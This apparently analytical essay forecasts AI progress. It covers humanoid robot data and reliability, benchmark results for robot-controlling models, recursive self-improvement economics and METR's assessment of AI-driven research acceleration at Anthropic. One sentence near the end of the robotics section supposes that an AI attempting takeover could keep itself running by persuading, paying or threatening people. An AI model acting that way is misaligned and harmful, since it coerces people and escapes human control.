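A fleet of 100,000 humanoid robots could exist by the end of 2026. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and forecasters expect around 82,000 to ship in 2026, according to *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). With the roughly 15,000 that shipped in 2025, the total would be close to 100,000. But 6,000 hours a year means more than 16 hours every day, and few of these robots have enough work to run that long. The research firm Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026,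 as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports. Companies need data to make robots useful, but that data is expensive to collect until the robots are already doing useful work.

People can break this circle by recording themselves. Maniformer pays people about $12 for each usable hour they record while doing housework with its hand-held grippers. At that rate, 876 million hours would cost about $10.5 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Getting enough variety is harder. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, cleans a customer's home for free the first time so that a cleaner wearing sensors can record the work. It charges for later visits because a second recording of the same kitchen is worth less.

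Research on how robot learning scales suggests that Asimov has its prices right. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University, found that performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in the training data. Past a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environment hardly helped. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to reach about 90% success at two tasks in new places. So robots benefit from scaling, at least on single tasks, but total hours are a poor measure of the data they need.

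Goldberg's number has the same weakness. An hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry contain different amounts and kinds of information, and a VLA has already learned a lot about objects from training on text and images. His figure shows how little robot data exists, but we can't use it to predict when there will be enough.

### Whether more demonstrations would be enough

A million hours is about the total waking experience of ten 17-year-olds. If a robot trained on that much data still can't tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, the problem is probably not the amount of data.

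*MIT Technology Review* interviewed roboticists in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the report. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, calls the idea that more training data is the answer "fundamentally flawed". Yann LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robots. He said at Davos in January that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has long wanted machines to learn to predict how the world will change and to plan with those predictions, instead of copying what people do.

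Many robot companies are betting against them. Yao Maoqing, who co-founded the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and runs Maniformer, says most teams in the industry expect robots to follow the same scaling laws as language models (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*). He sells robots and data, so he has an interest in this being true.

The best-known recent evidence for generalisation is ambiguous. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, reported that its π0.7 model seemed able to combine skills it had learned separately. The model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company believed it had never been trained on. The company later found small amounts of relevant data in the training set. Learning a lot from a little data would also be valuable, but we can't tell from one near-success how often the model would manage the task in other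 kitchens. According to the *MIT Technology Review* report, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a VLA that runs on a two-armed machine called ALOHA 2, can do complex tasks it has seen before but is very likely to fail at anything outside its training data.

### Touch, contact and the blind gymnast

Rodney Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and used to direct MIT's AI laboratory. He argues that companies can't teach robots dexterity from videos of people at work, because a video leaves out what the hands feel. Speech and vision systems learned from recordings of sound and light, but nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, or a large collection of such recordings.

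Robots' touch sensors are also far behind human touch. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says in the Hindustan Times article that robotic hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match human sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. The Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* says a robot can watch for signs that it is squashing fruit, but calls vision an imperfect substitute for touch.

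Simulation avoids the shortage of data for some skills, because a simulated robot can repeat a movement thousands of times in seconds. Humanoids learned acrobatics this way. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). But Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, compares such a robot to a blindfolded gymnast who performs a routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child gets in the way. Developers can add random kerbs to the simulation. Cloth, food and a plug that almost fits its socket are much harder to simulate, because small errors in the physics of contact change the outcome.

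Some companies now train robots inside world models, which generate something like an interactive video of a scene. World models are messier and more realistic than hand-built simulators, but they become unreliable in situations their training data don't cover.

Remotely controlled robots offer a way to test how much touch matters. In the RoboDojo benchmark, three experts using virtual-reality headsets succeeded on 76% of their attempts at simulated tasks, even though they couldn't feel the objects. On real arms, with a different control rig, human operators succeeded every time. So existing grippers can do a good deal of useful work, and the robots' main limitation on these tasks was their control software. Brooks could partly answer that people found the simulated tasks requiring precision hardest. The designers also chose tasks that these arms could do, which excludes finding a light switch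 in the dark or feeling for a pulse.

### What the robot models managed in July 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, trained 30 robot models for the same simulated two-armed robot and gave most of them 150 attempts at each of 42 tasks. In one task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt and the robot later has to pick out another of the same kind. In others, the designers change the lighting and background and scatter up to 25 irrelevant objects over the table. The table compares the best robot model in each category with the human operators:

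| Category | Best robot model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| New surroundings and clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Best overall average | 8.8% | 76.0% |

These models had already done well on easier tests, and several had trained on large, general robot datasets. Their collapse on open-ended instructions is especially striking because VLAs were supposed to inherit their understanding of language from the general models they were built on.

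Chen and colleagues also tested ten of the models on real arms, with ten attempts at each of 18 tasks. The best, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger or put the cap on a pen. They did not test π0.7, so these results are not the company's best.

### When a general model takes over the robot

The dispute over VLAs may matter less if language models can control robots directly. The MIT researcher Phillip Isola suggested in *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026) that they could soon do so, using robots as tools in the way they already use web browsers. He thought this could spread very quickly, because a VLA usually has to be adapted to each type of robot, whereas a general model in a data centre could control any machine with an internet connection. Each new version of the model would also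 improve all those machines at once.

At the time, he judged that such models were still far worse at controlling robots than purpose-built software. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. These are the reported scores on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
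| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 64.9% |

If the scores are comparable with those in July, the gap between the best of these models and human operators is only 11 percentage points. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* also quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 handles robots better even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. That would seriously weaken the argument from the data gap, because it would mean that a model can learn much of what it needs for handling objects from text, images and programming.

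One reason for caution is that Anthropic claims to beat only "most" systems built for robots, although in July a score of just 10% would have beaten all of them. Either some specialised models have improved enormously since then, or Anthropic's comparison differs from the published one. Another reason is that performance also depends on the harness. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that language models do badly when people haven't built high-level functions for them, but that a good agent loop can make up for this. CaP-Agent0, which had only low-level building blocks, did about as well as π0.5 in a test with moved objects and reworded instructions.

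A robot also has to respond in real time, whereas a simulator can pause while a model thinks. Isola lists delay and lower reliability as the main remaining problems, though he expects both to be surmountable. In Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone was by June 2026 about 20 times faster than the quickest human team had been at the tasks that people had completed the year before, when an earlier Claude couldn't connect to the robot. Those tasks were largely programming, however. Delay was still a problem when Claude tried to control a ball, which requires constant small corrections, and Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) stress in *Project Fetch* that language models have not solved robotics.

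Even on a cautious reading, there was a big change in four months. It resembles the sudden improvement in computer vision around 2012. Researchers at the November conference joked darkly about losing their jobs to Astra, but ChinaTalk concluded from the conference that general-purpose robots were still a long way off.

### From a success rate to a day's work

A 65% success rate is impressive in robotics research but too low for a robot to be useful at work. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.99%, it still makes one. Mistakes such as breaking a plate or dropping a patient can't be undone, whereas the damage from an office software failure usually can.

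Establishing high reliability also takes a lot of evidence. A robot that works 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, one would have to watch about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A video shows one attempt, which Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* may be the only success in a hundred. Rivière and Denain (2026) likewise caution in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task may look solved in a demonstration even though the robot's performance is brittle in use.

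AgiBot has the strongest public claim to factory-level reliability. In June 2026, it streamed its robots live for six days, and it reports that they completed over 64,000 manufacturing tasks with 99.99% success. That implies about six failures, in a sample large enough to be informative. But the robots had practised in eight-hour night sessions for a month beforehand. The result suggests that companies can already make a robot very reliable at a fixed job, as they have done for decades with simpler machines. It provides little evidence about how reliable a robot would be if it had to do a different job each day.

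Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use worldwide repeat a single task. Agility's robots move bins. Elon Musk said in January that only some of Tesla's Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in its factories. The 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. In a Shanghai hotel, five robots from the Chinese company Keenon greet guests, deliver room service and clean. This is closer to varied work, but Keenon gives no failure rate.

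Long tasks are a further difficulty for robots. According to Understanding AI, the best demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours. Software agents have recently gone from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting days, and a general model that controls a robot might carry over some of that ability.

The people who build robots have shortened their forecasts, but not to one or two years. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently said that three years ago his forecast for robots in daily life would have been "probably not in my lifetime". He now expects them in 5 to 10 years. Hurst thinks it will take 10 years before robots do useful work in homes. Yao expects a breakthrough like that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in three to five years. He means a robot that could do common everyday tasks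 with 80–90% success. That success rate made a chatbot popular, but his own customers would not accept it in their factories.

Brooks expects the longest wait. In 2018, he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he saw no general solution in sight. He made that judgement before the autumn results, but they don't contradict it because none involved lifting a person.

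### Building the machines

Even a perfect controller would need a robot body. One roboticist told ChinaTalk that solving "the generalized robot brain" tomorrow would be only about 20% of the way to affecting the world. That is an offhand estimate, but the hardware does pose real problems. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, which is about 11 months of work for a joint that bends once a second for 6,000 hours a year. Longer-lasting batteries also make the robot heavier, which drains them faster.

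The cost of humanoid robots has fallen quickly. The equivalent of a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000, and the average price of humanoids made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. The best hands are still expensive, at $50,000 each. But a $20,000 robot with two such hands that lasted for 12,000 hours would cost $10 an hour before electricity and repairs, which is less than many workers in rich countries earn. If robots worked well, price would not stop companies from buying them.

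As an illustration, suppose 1.5 billion people do mainly physical work for 2,000 hours a year. A robot that works as fast as a person for 6,000 hours a year could replace three of them, so replacing them all would take 500 million robots. If production started at 82,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, manufacturers would reach that total around 2038. If it grew fivefold every year, somewhat less than the growth since 2024, they would reach it by about 2032. Sustaining either pace would require a vast expansion of factories and mines.

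Supply chains could slow the spread of humanoid robots. Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and Western manufacturers depend on China for the rare-earth magnets in their robots' motors. In July 2026, American regulators put new foreign-made humanoids and their parts on an import blacklist, though vendors can still sell models that already have a licence. But governments could remove these obstacles, and a country that feared falling behind might do so quickly.

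### Whether transformation has to wait for robots

People with short timelines mostly expect AI to automate research first, and automated researchers to then solve robotics much faster than people could. Newman describes this belief as widespread in San Francisco, where many also expect robots to cause explosive growth by building more robots. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years there will be a robot that can assemble copies of itself. He reasons that general AI can already plan complex work, so a robot only has to perform each movement reliably.

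ENPIRE offers some early support, because its coding agents improved robots by running their own experiments. But faster software research would not speed up everything equally. If the roboticist is right that the controller takes 20% of the time, a ten-year project would still take eight years even if AI solved the controller overnight. AI could also design better hands, motors and factories, but someone would still have to build and test them, and AI would not make a wire wear out any sooner in a durability test.

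If robots take years longer, physical work could limit growth in the meantime. Let *s* be the share of the economy that consists of physical tasks, and suppose AI makes everything else practically free. All workers then move into physical work. Output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/*s*)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily cheap office work can take the place of scarce physical work. At σ = 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit. If physical tasks make up half the economy, the results are:

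| σ | Maximum rise in output | Average growth if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7% a year |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 15% a year |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 41% a year |

Sustaining 30% growth for a decade multiplies output by almost 14, which requires a σ of about 0.74. Nobody knows the right value for a change this large. People can watch an AI-made film instead of going out to dinner, but they can't live in a better-designed building until somebody builds it. The calculation also assumes that physical work gets no more productive, which is probably too pessimistic. AI could direct inexperienced workers step by step and invent better tools, even if none came close to being a general-purpose robot.

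The need for physical work doesn't rule out a large boom before robots arrive, but it makes decades of explosive growth without them implausible. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* says workable humanoids are not far off, although today's still struggle to fold a bedsheet. If that is right, physical work would not limit growth for long.

Whether robots are needed also depends on which event someone is forecasting. Of Ord's three markers of transformative AI, leaving half of all people permanently unemployable would almost certainly require robots, because displaced office workers could otherwise take physical jobs. Doubling the rate of technological progress might not require them, at least in fields where most of the work is computation. Biology and materials science would still need someone to run the experiments. An AI that tried to take over from humanity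 would need to control physical infrastructure to keep itself running, but it might manage this for a while by persuading, paying or threatening people.

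## Whether AI could speed up AI research first

People with short timelines expect AI to close the gaps in its own abilities, including in robotics. They can accept much of what people with long timelines say about dexterity, learning on the job and everyday judgement, as long as coding and reasoning are enough to automate AI research. Faster research could then supply the missing abilities, and a problem that would have taken people until 2040 might take automated researchers a year or two.

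Much of the case for short timelines depends on the premise that AI could speed up AI research first. Without that acceleration, the argument from falling domains gives dates in the 2030s. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

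### The loop, step by step

The boldest version of the idea is the software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It would go like this:

1. A company's models become good enough to do most of its researchers' work.
2. The company runs thousands of copies on chips it already has, and they look for better training methods and more efficient code.
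3. With the improved software, the same chips can train a more capable model or run more copies of an equally capable one.
4. The company trains that model and puts it to work on research.
5. The new researchers are more numerous or more able than the old ones, so the next improvement comes sooner, unless it is also harder to find.

We can measure the improvement in step 3 as software efficiency, which doubles whenever the training compute needed for a given level of ability halves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

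Each cycle of AI speeding up AI research also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. A company has to train, test and deploy each new model before that model can help develop the next one, so even a strong feedback loop may take months to become noticeable.

### Why the returns have to exceed one

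Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI research could be different because AI systems can do the research, but progress accelerates only if the supply of researchers, including AI systems, grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Let *r* be the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. After efficiency has doubled once, keeping up the same pace requires

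2^(1/*r*)

times as much effort. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So the available effort doubles, and whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on whether 2^(1/*r*) is more or less than 2:

| Returns (*r*) | Effort needed to keep the pace | Effort available | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
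| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 6, 6, 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 6, 4.2, 3 months |

The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. With *r* = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. No real technology can keep doubling forever, and some parts will reach their limits early. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. But several quick doublings before a limit could still matter a great deal.

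### The compute that experiments need

The calculation so far assumes that research needs only more researchers. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil objected that AI research also requires experimental compute and data. He expected that if a company multiplied its researchers many times over with little more compute or data, shortages of these would stop the explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

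A production function, which gives the output from each mix of inputs, shows how far research labour could replace experimental compute at a given elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on labour, *L*, and compute, *K*, research output is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Set *L*, *K* and *Y* all to 1 today, then increase the labour and leave the compute alone. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and output approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

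| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | no cap |

At σ = 0.5, a million AI researchers would speed up research hardly more than a hundredfold increase in staff would. These caps are lower than those for physical work at the same σ, because office workers can move into physical jobs but researchers can't do the work of chips.

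The caps also depend on the weights. In another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, the caps fall to 1.5 times at σ = 0.5 and 5 times at σ = 0.8.

One reply is that *K* grows even if the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets a company train the same experimental model with less compute and so run more experiments. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments, find bugs before a run starts, and stop a hopeless run early.

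Erdil's strongest counterargument is that many important software gains seem to work only at large scale. An idea that will matter in a huge model may look useless in a small one, so a company can't find it by running thousands of small tests. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives this some support. It found that pre-training became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale, which over five years multiplies efficiency by about 8 and 98. Small models did benefit, so Erdil's claim is too strong if he means that most gains vanish at small scale. But if a good part of past progress depended on ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed supply of chips could not match that pace.

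He is less convincing about data. According to another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would ease as the software improved. Better software would help a company get more out of existing text, but it wouldn't supply information nobody has recorded, such as what a robot's fingers should feel.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

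If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in effort).

Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, which puts *r* at exactly 1, the borderline. But they also list several other estimates of efficiency growth. Keeping effort at threefold a year, these imply very different returns:

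| Estimated growth in efficiency per year | *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small scale) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, largest scale) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.1 |

Growth in effort is also uncertain. Companies' headcounts include people who do no research, and few companies publish what they spend on experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that use of compute was already large, total effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, and returns have been lower than they look.

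Cunningham and colleagues then estimate whether today's loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Better software has to raise capability, which has to raise research effort, which has to improve the software again. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. With *r* = 1, research effort would have to grow by the same factor to keep the loop going, so each point on the index has to make research about 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9%, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents appeared.

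On these numbers, the loop's strength is 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6. A strength of 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but they think the 9% has been rising and don't rule out such acceleration starting soon.

Changing one input, the growth rate of software efficiency, is enough to reverse this conclusion, and the published data can't settle what that rate is. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort still triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%.

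Evidence on how far labour can replace compute is even thinner. One study tried to infer it from changes in relative prices and reached no firm result. Companies could test this by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise concludes that there is too little evidence to forecast automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

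### How much of the research AI does now

Erdil also doubts that AI could automate research while it is still bad at other remote work. He argues that a researcher's job is full of messy details that people overlook when they picture it as writing code and interpreting results. If so, the weaknesses that keep AI from doing other remote work will also keep it from doing research, and research will not be automated much before remote work in general.

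Tests of single research skills make AI research look nearly automated. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the models still often fail at complex debugging.

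Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a researcher's whole job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results, and a repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. But the agents executed the work competently and showed poor judgement about what makes a result worth having, as Erdil would expect.

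In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks in September as flat. The October figures are hard to read that way, because the agents' success on the longer tasks had nearly tripled since March.

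Anthropic publishes an automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings, and the first 26% of the work to be automated is probably the easiest.

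Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's engineers have already run into it. Each of them merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review then became the constraint.

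### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing records and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

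METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

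Most of the models used as evidence of the acceleration were not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times was lower because it left out the newest models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, adding roughly 70% to the old pace. AI does this mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

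Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a staff survey when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, including the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. This caution is reasonable, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

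The estimate of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate improvement at messier work. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

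Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and he agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

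It is possible but unlikely that Anthropic is hiding evidence of its own slowness, because its earlier public statements erred toward understating the speedup from AI. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

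The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign. The policy uses the term "dramatically accelerated progress" for capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

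### From double speed to an explosion

A doubled pace of progress isn't yet an explosion. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace then doubles every year, they will bring about twenty years' worth. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. But one year of data can't show whether the acceleration will compound.

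A loop too weak to sustain itself could also have produced METR's result. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength 0.6 eventually makes software progress about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, even ignoring growth in training compute. Progress then stays at that speed as long as staff and experimental compute keep growing as before, and slows down if they stop growing. The case for short timelines requires the strength to rise above 1, which could happen if each new model helped research more than the last.

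METR's estimate somewhat weakens the argument from experimental compute. Growth in training compute didn't accelerate, so software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Cunningham and colleagues put past growth at about threefold a year for software efficiency and four- to fivefold for training compute, so software supplied roughly 40% of the combined growth. For AI to add 70% to the overall pace, it would have to make software progress about 2.7 times as fast. Under the production function, the pace of software progress can at most double when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.8, a 2.7-fold speed-up would take about ten times as much research labour, close to what the employees reported.

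This is suggestive at best, because it applies industry-wide estimates to one company and assumes that experimental compute grew no faster than before. It also depends on METR's central estimate. If the overall acceleration is only 1.4 times and AI again accounts for 80% of it, software progress is about 1.8 times as fast, which is below even the lower cap. The central estimate would also mean that Anthropic's software efficiency is now growing about thirtyfold a year, which is so fast that some of the gain may be specific to the benchmarks.

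METR found no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so METR has little confidence in the conclusion. Zvi emphasises that nobody has found a clear bottleneck. That is a fair reply to people who were sure one would have appeared by now, but a bottleneck that only limits progress once AI labour has grown a hundredfold would not be visible yet.

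Progress could also come in a spurt and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute that process uses, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where checking takes many. An explosion would require AI to become good at both kinds of work.

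Even if AI research sped up, the other gaps might remain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to speed up. If AI lags at an everyday job because researchers haven't found the right learning method, automated researchers may well find it, but better algorithms will help less if the problem is that nobody has recorded the relevant data. The case for short timelines therefore depends on most of the gaps being ones that research on computers can close. Continual learning may be one of these, since it looks like a problem of method, but the robots' lack of touch probably isn't.

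In 2025, Erdil estimated about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the following decade while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. He called his own arguments against such a speedup "not very strong", and thought it about as likely as not if they failed. He expects AI to cause explosive growth eventually, but through a larger loop in which automation raises output across the economy and the proceeds pay for more chips, more data and further automation. That loop can start only after AI has taken over much of the world's other work, so it gives no reason to expect full automation of remote work any sooner.

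## Limits from compute, revenue and adoption

The broad economic loop Erdil expects and the fast research loop Kokotajlo expects both depend on chips. People on both sides accept that training compute can't keep growing at its recent pace far beyond 2030. In June 2025, Patel put that pace at over fourfold a year and argued that limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that can go into training all rule out continuing it into the next decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where the easy discoveries would run out too. He called the outlook for AGI "this decade or bust", although by "bust" he only meant a lower chance in each later year.

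If every tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI, fourfold annual growth gives a yearly chance of about 6%, because it covers 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly chance drops below 2%.

Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord sorted it by presidential term, shows a milder drop, from 35% for the term ending in January 2033 to 13% for the next. Much of that drop arises because the event may well have happened before the later term begins. Someone who held his views and reached January 2029 without it would give about 49% to the next four years. If it still hadn't happened by January 2033, they would give about 35% to the four years after that.

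### What it would cost to keep going

Fourfold growth gets expensive because chips improve much more slowly. Suppose a dollar buys 30% more computation each year and a watt 40% more. The cost of the largest training run then roughly triples every year, and its power use nearly does. The starting values in this table are only illustrative:

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | 0.5 gigawatts |
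| 2028 | $9 billion | 4 gigawatts |
| 2030 | $90 billion | 33 gigawatts |
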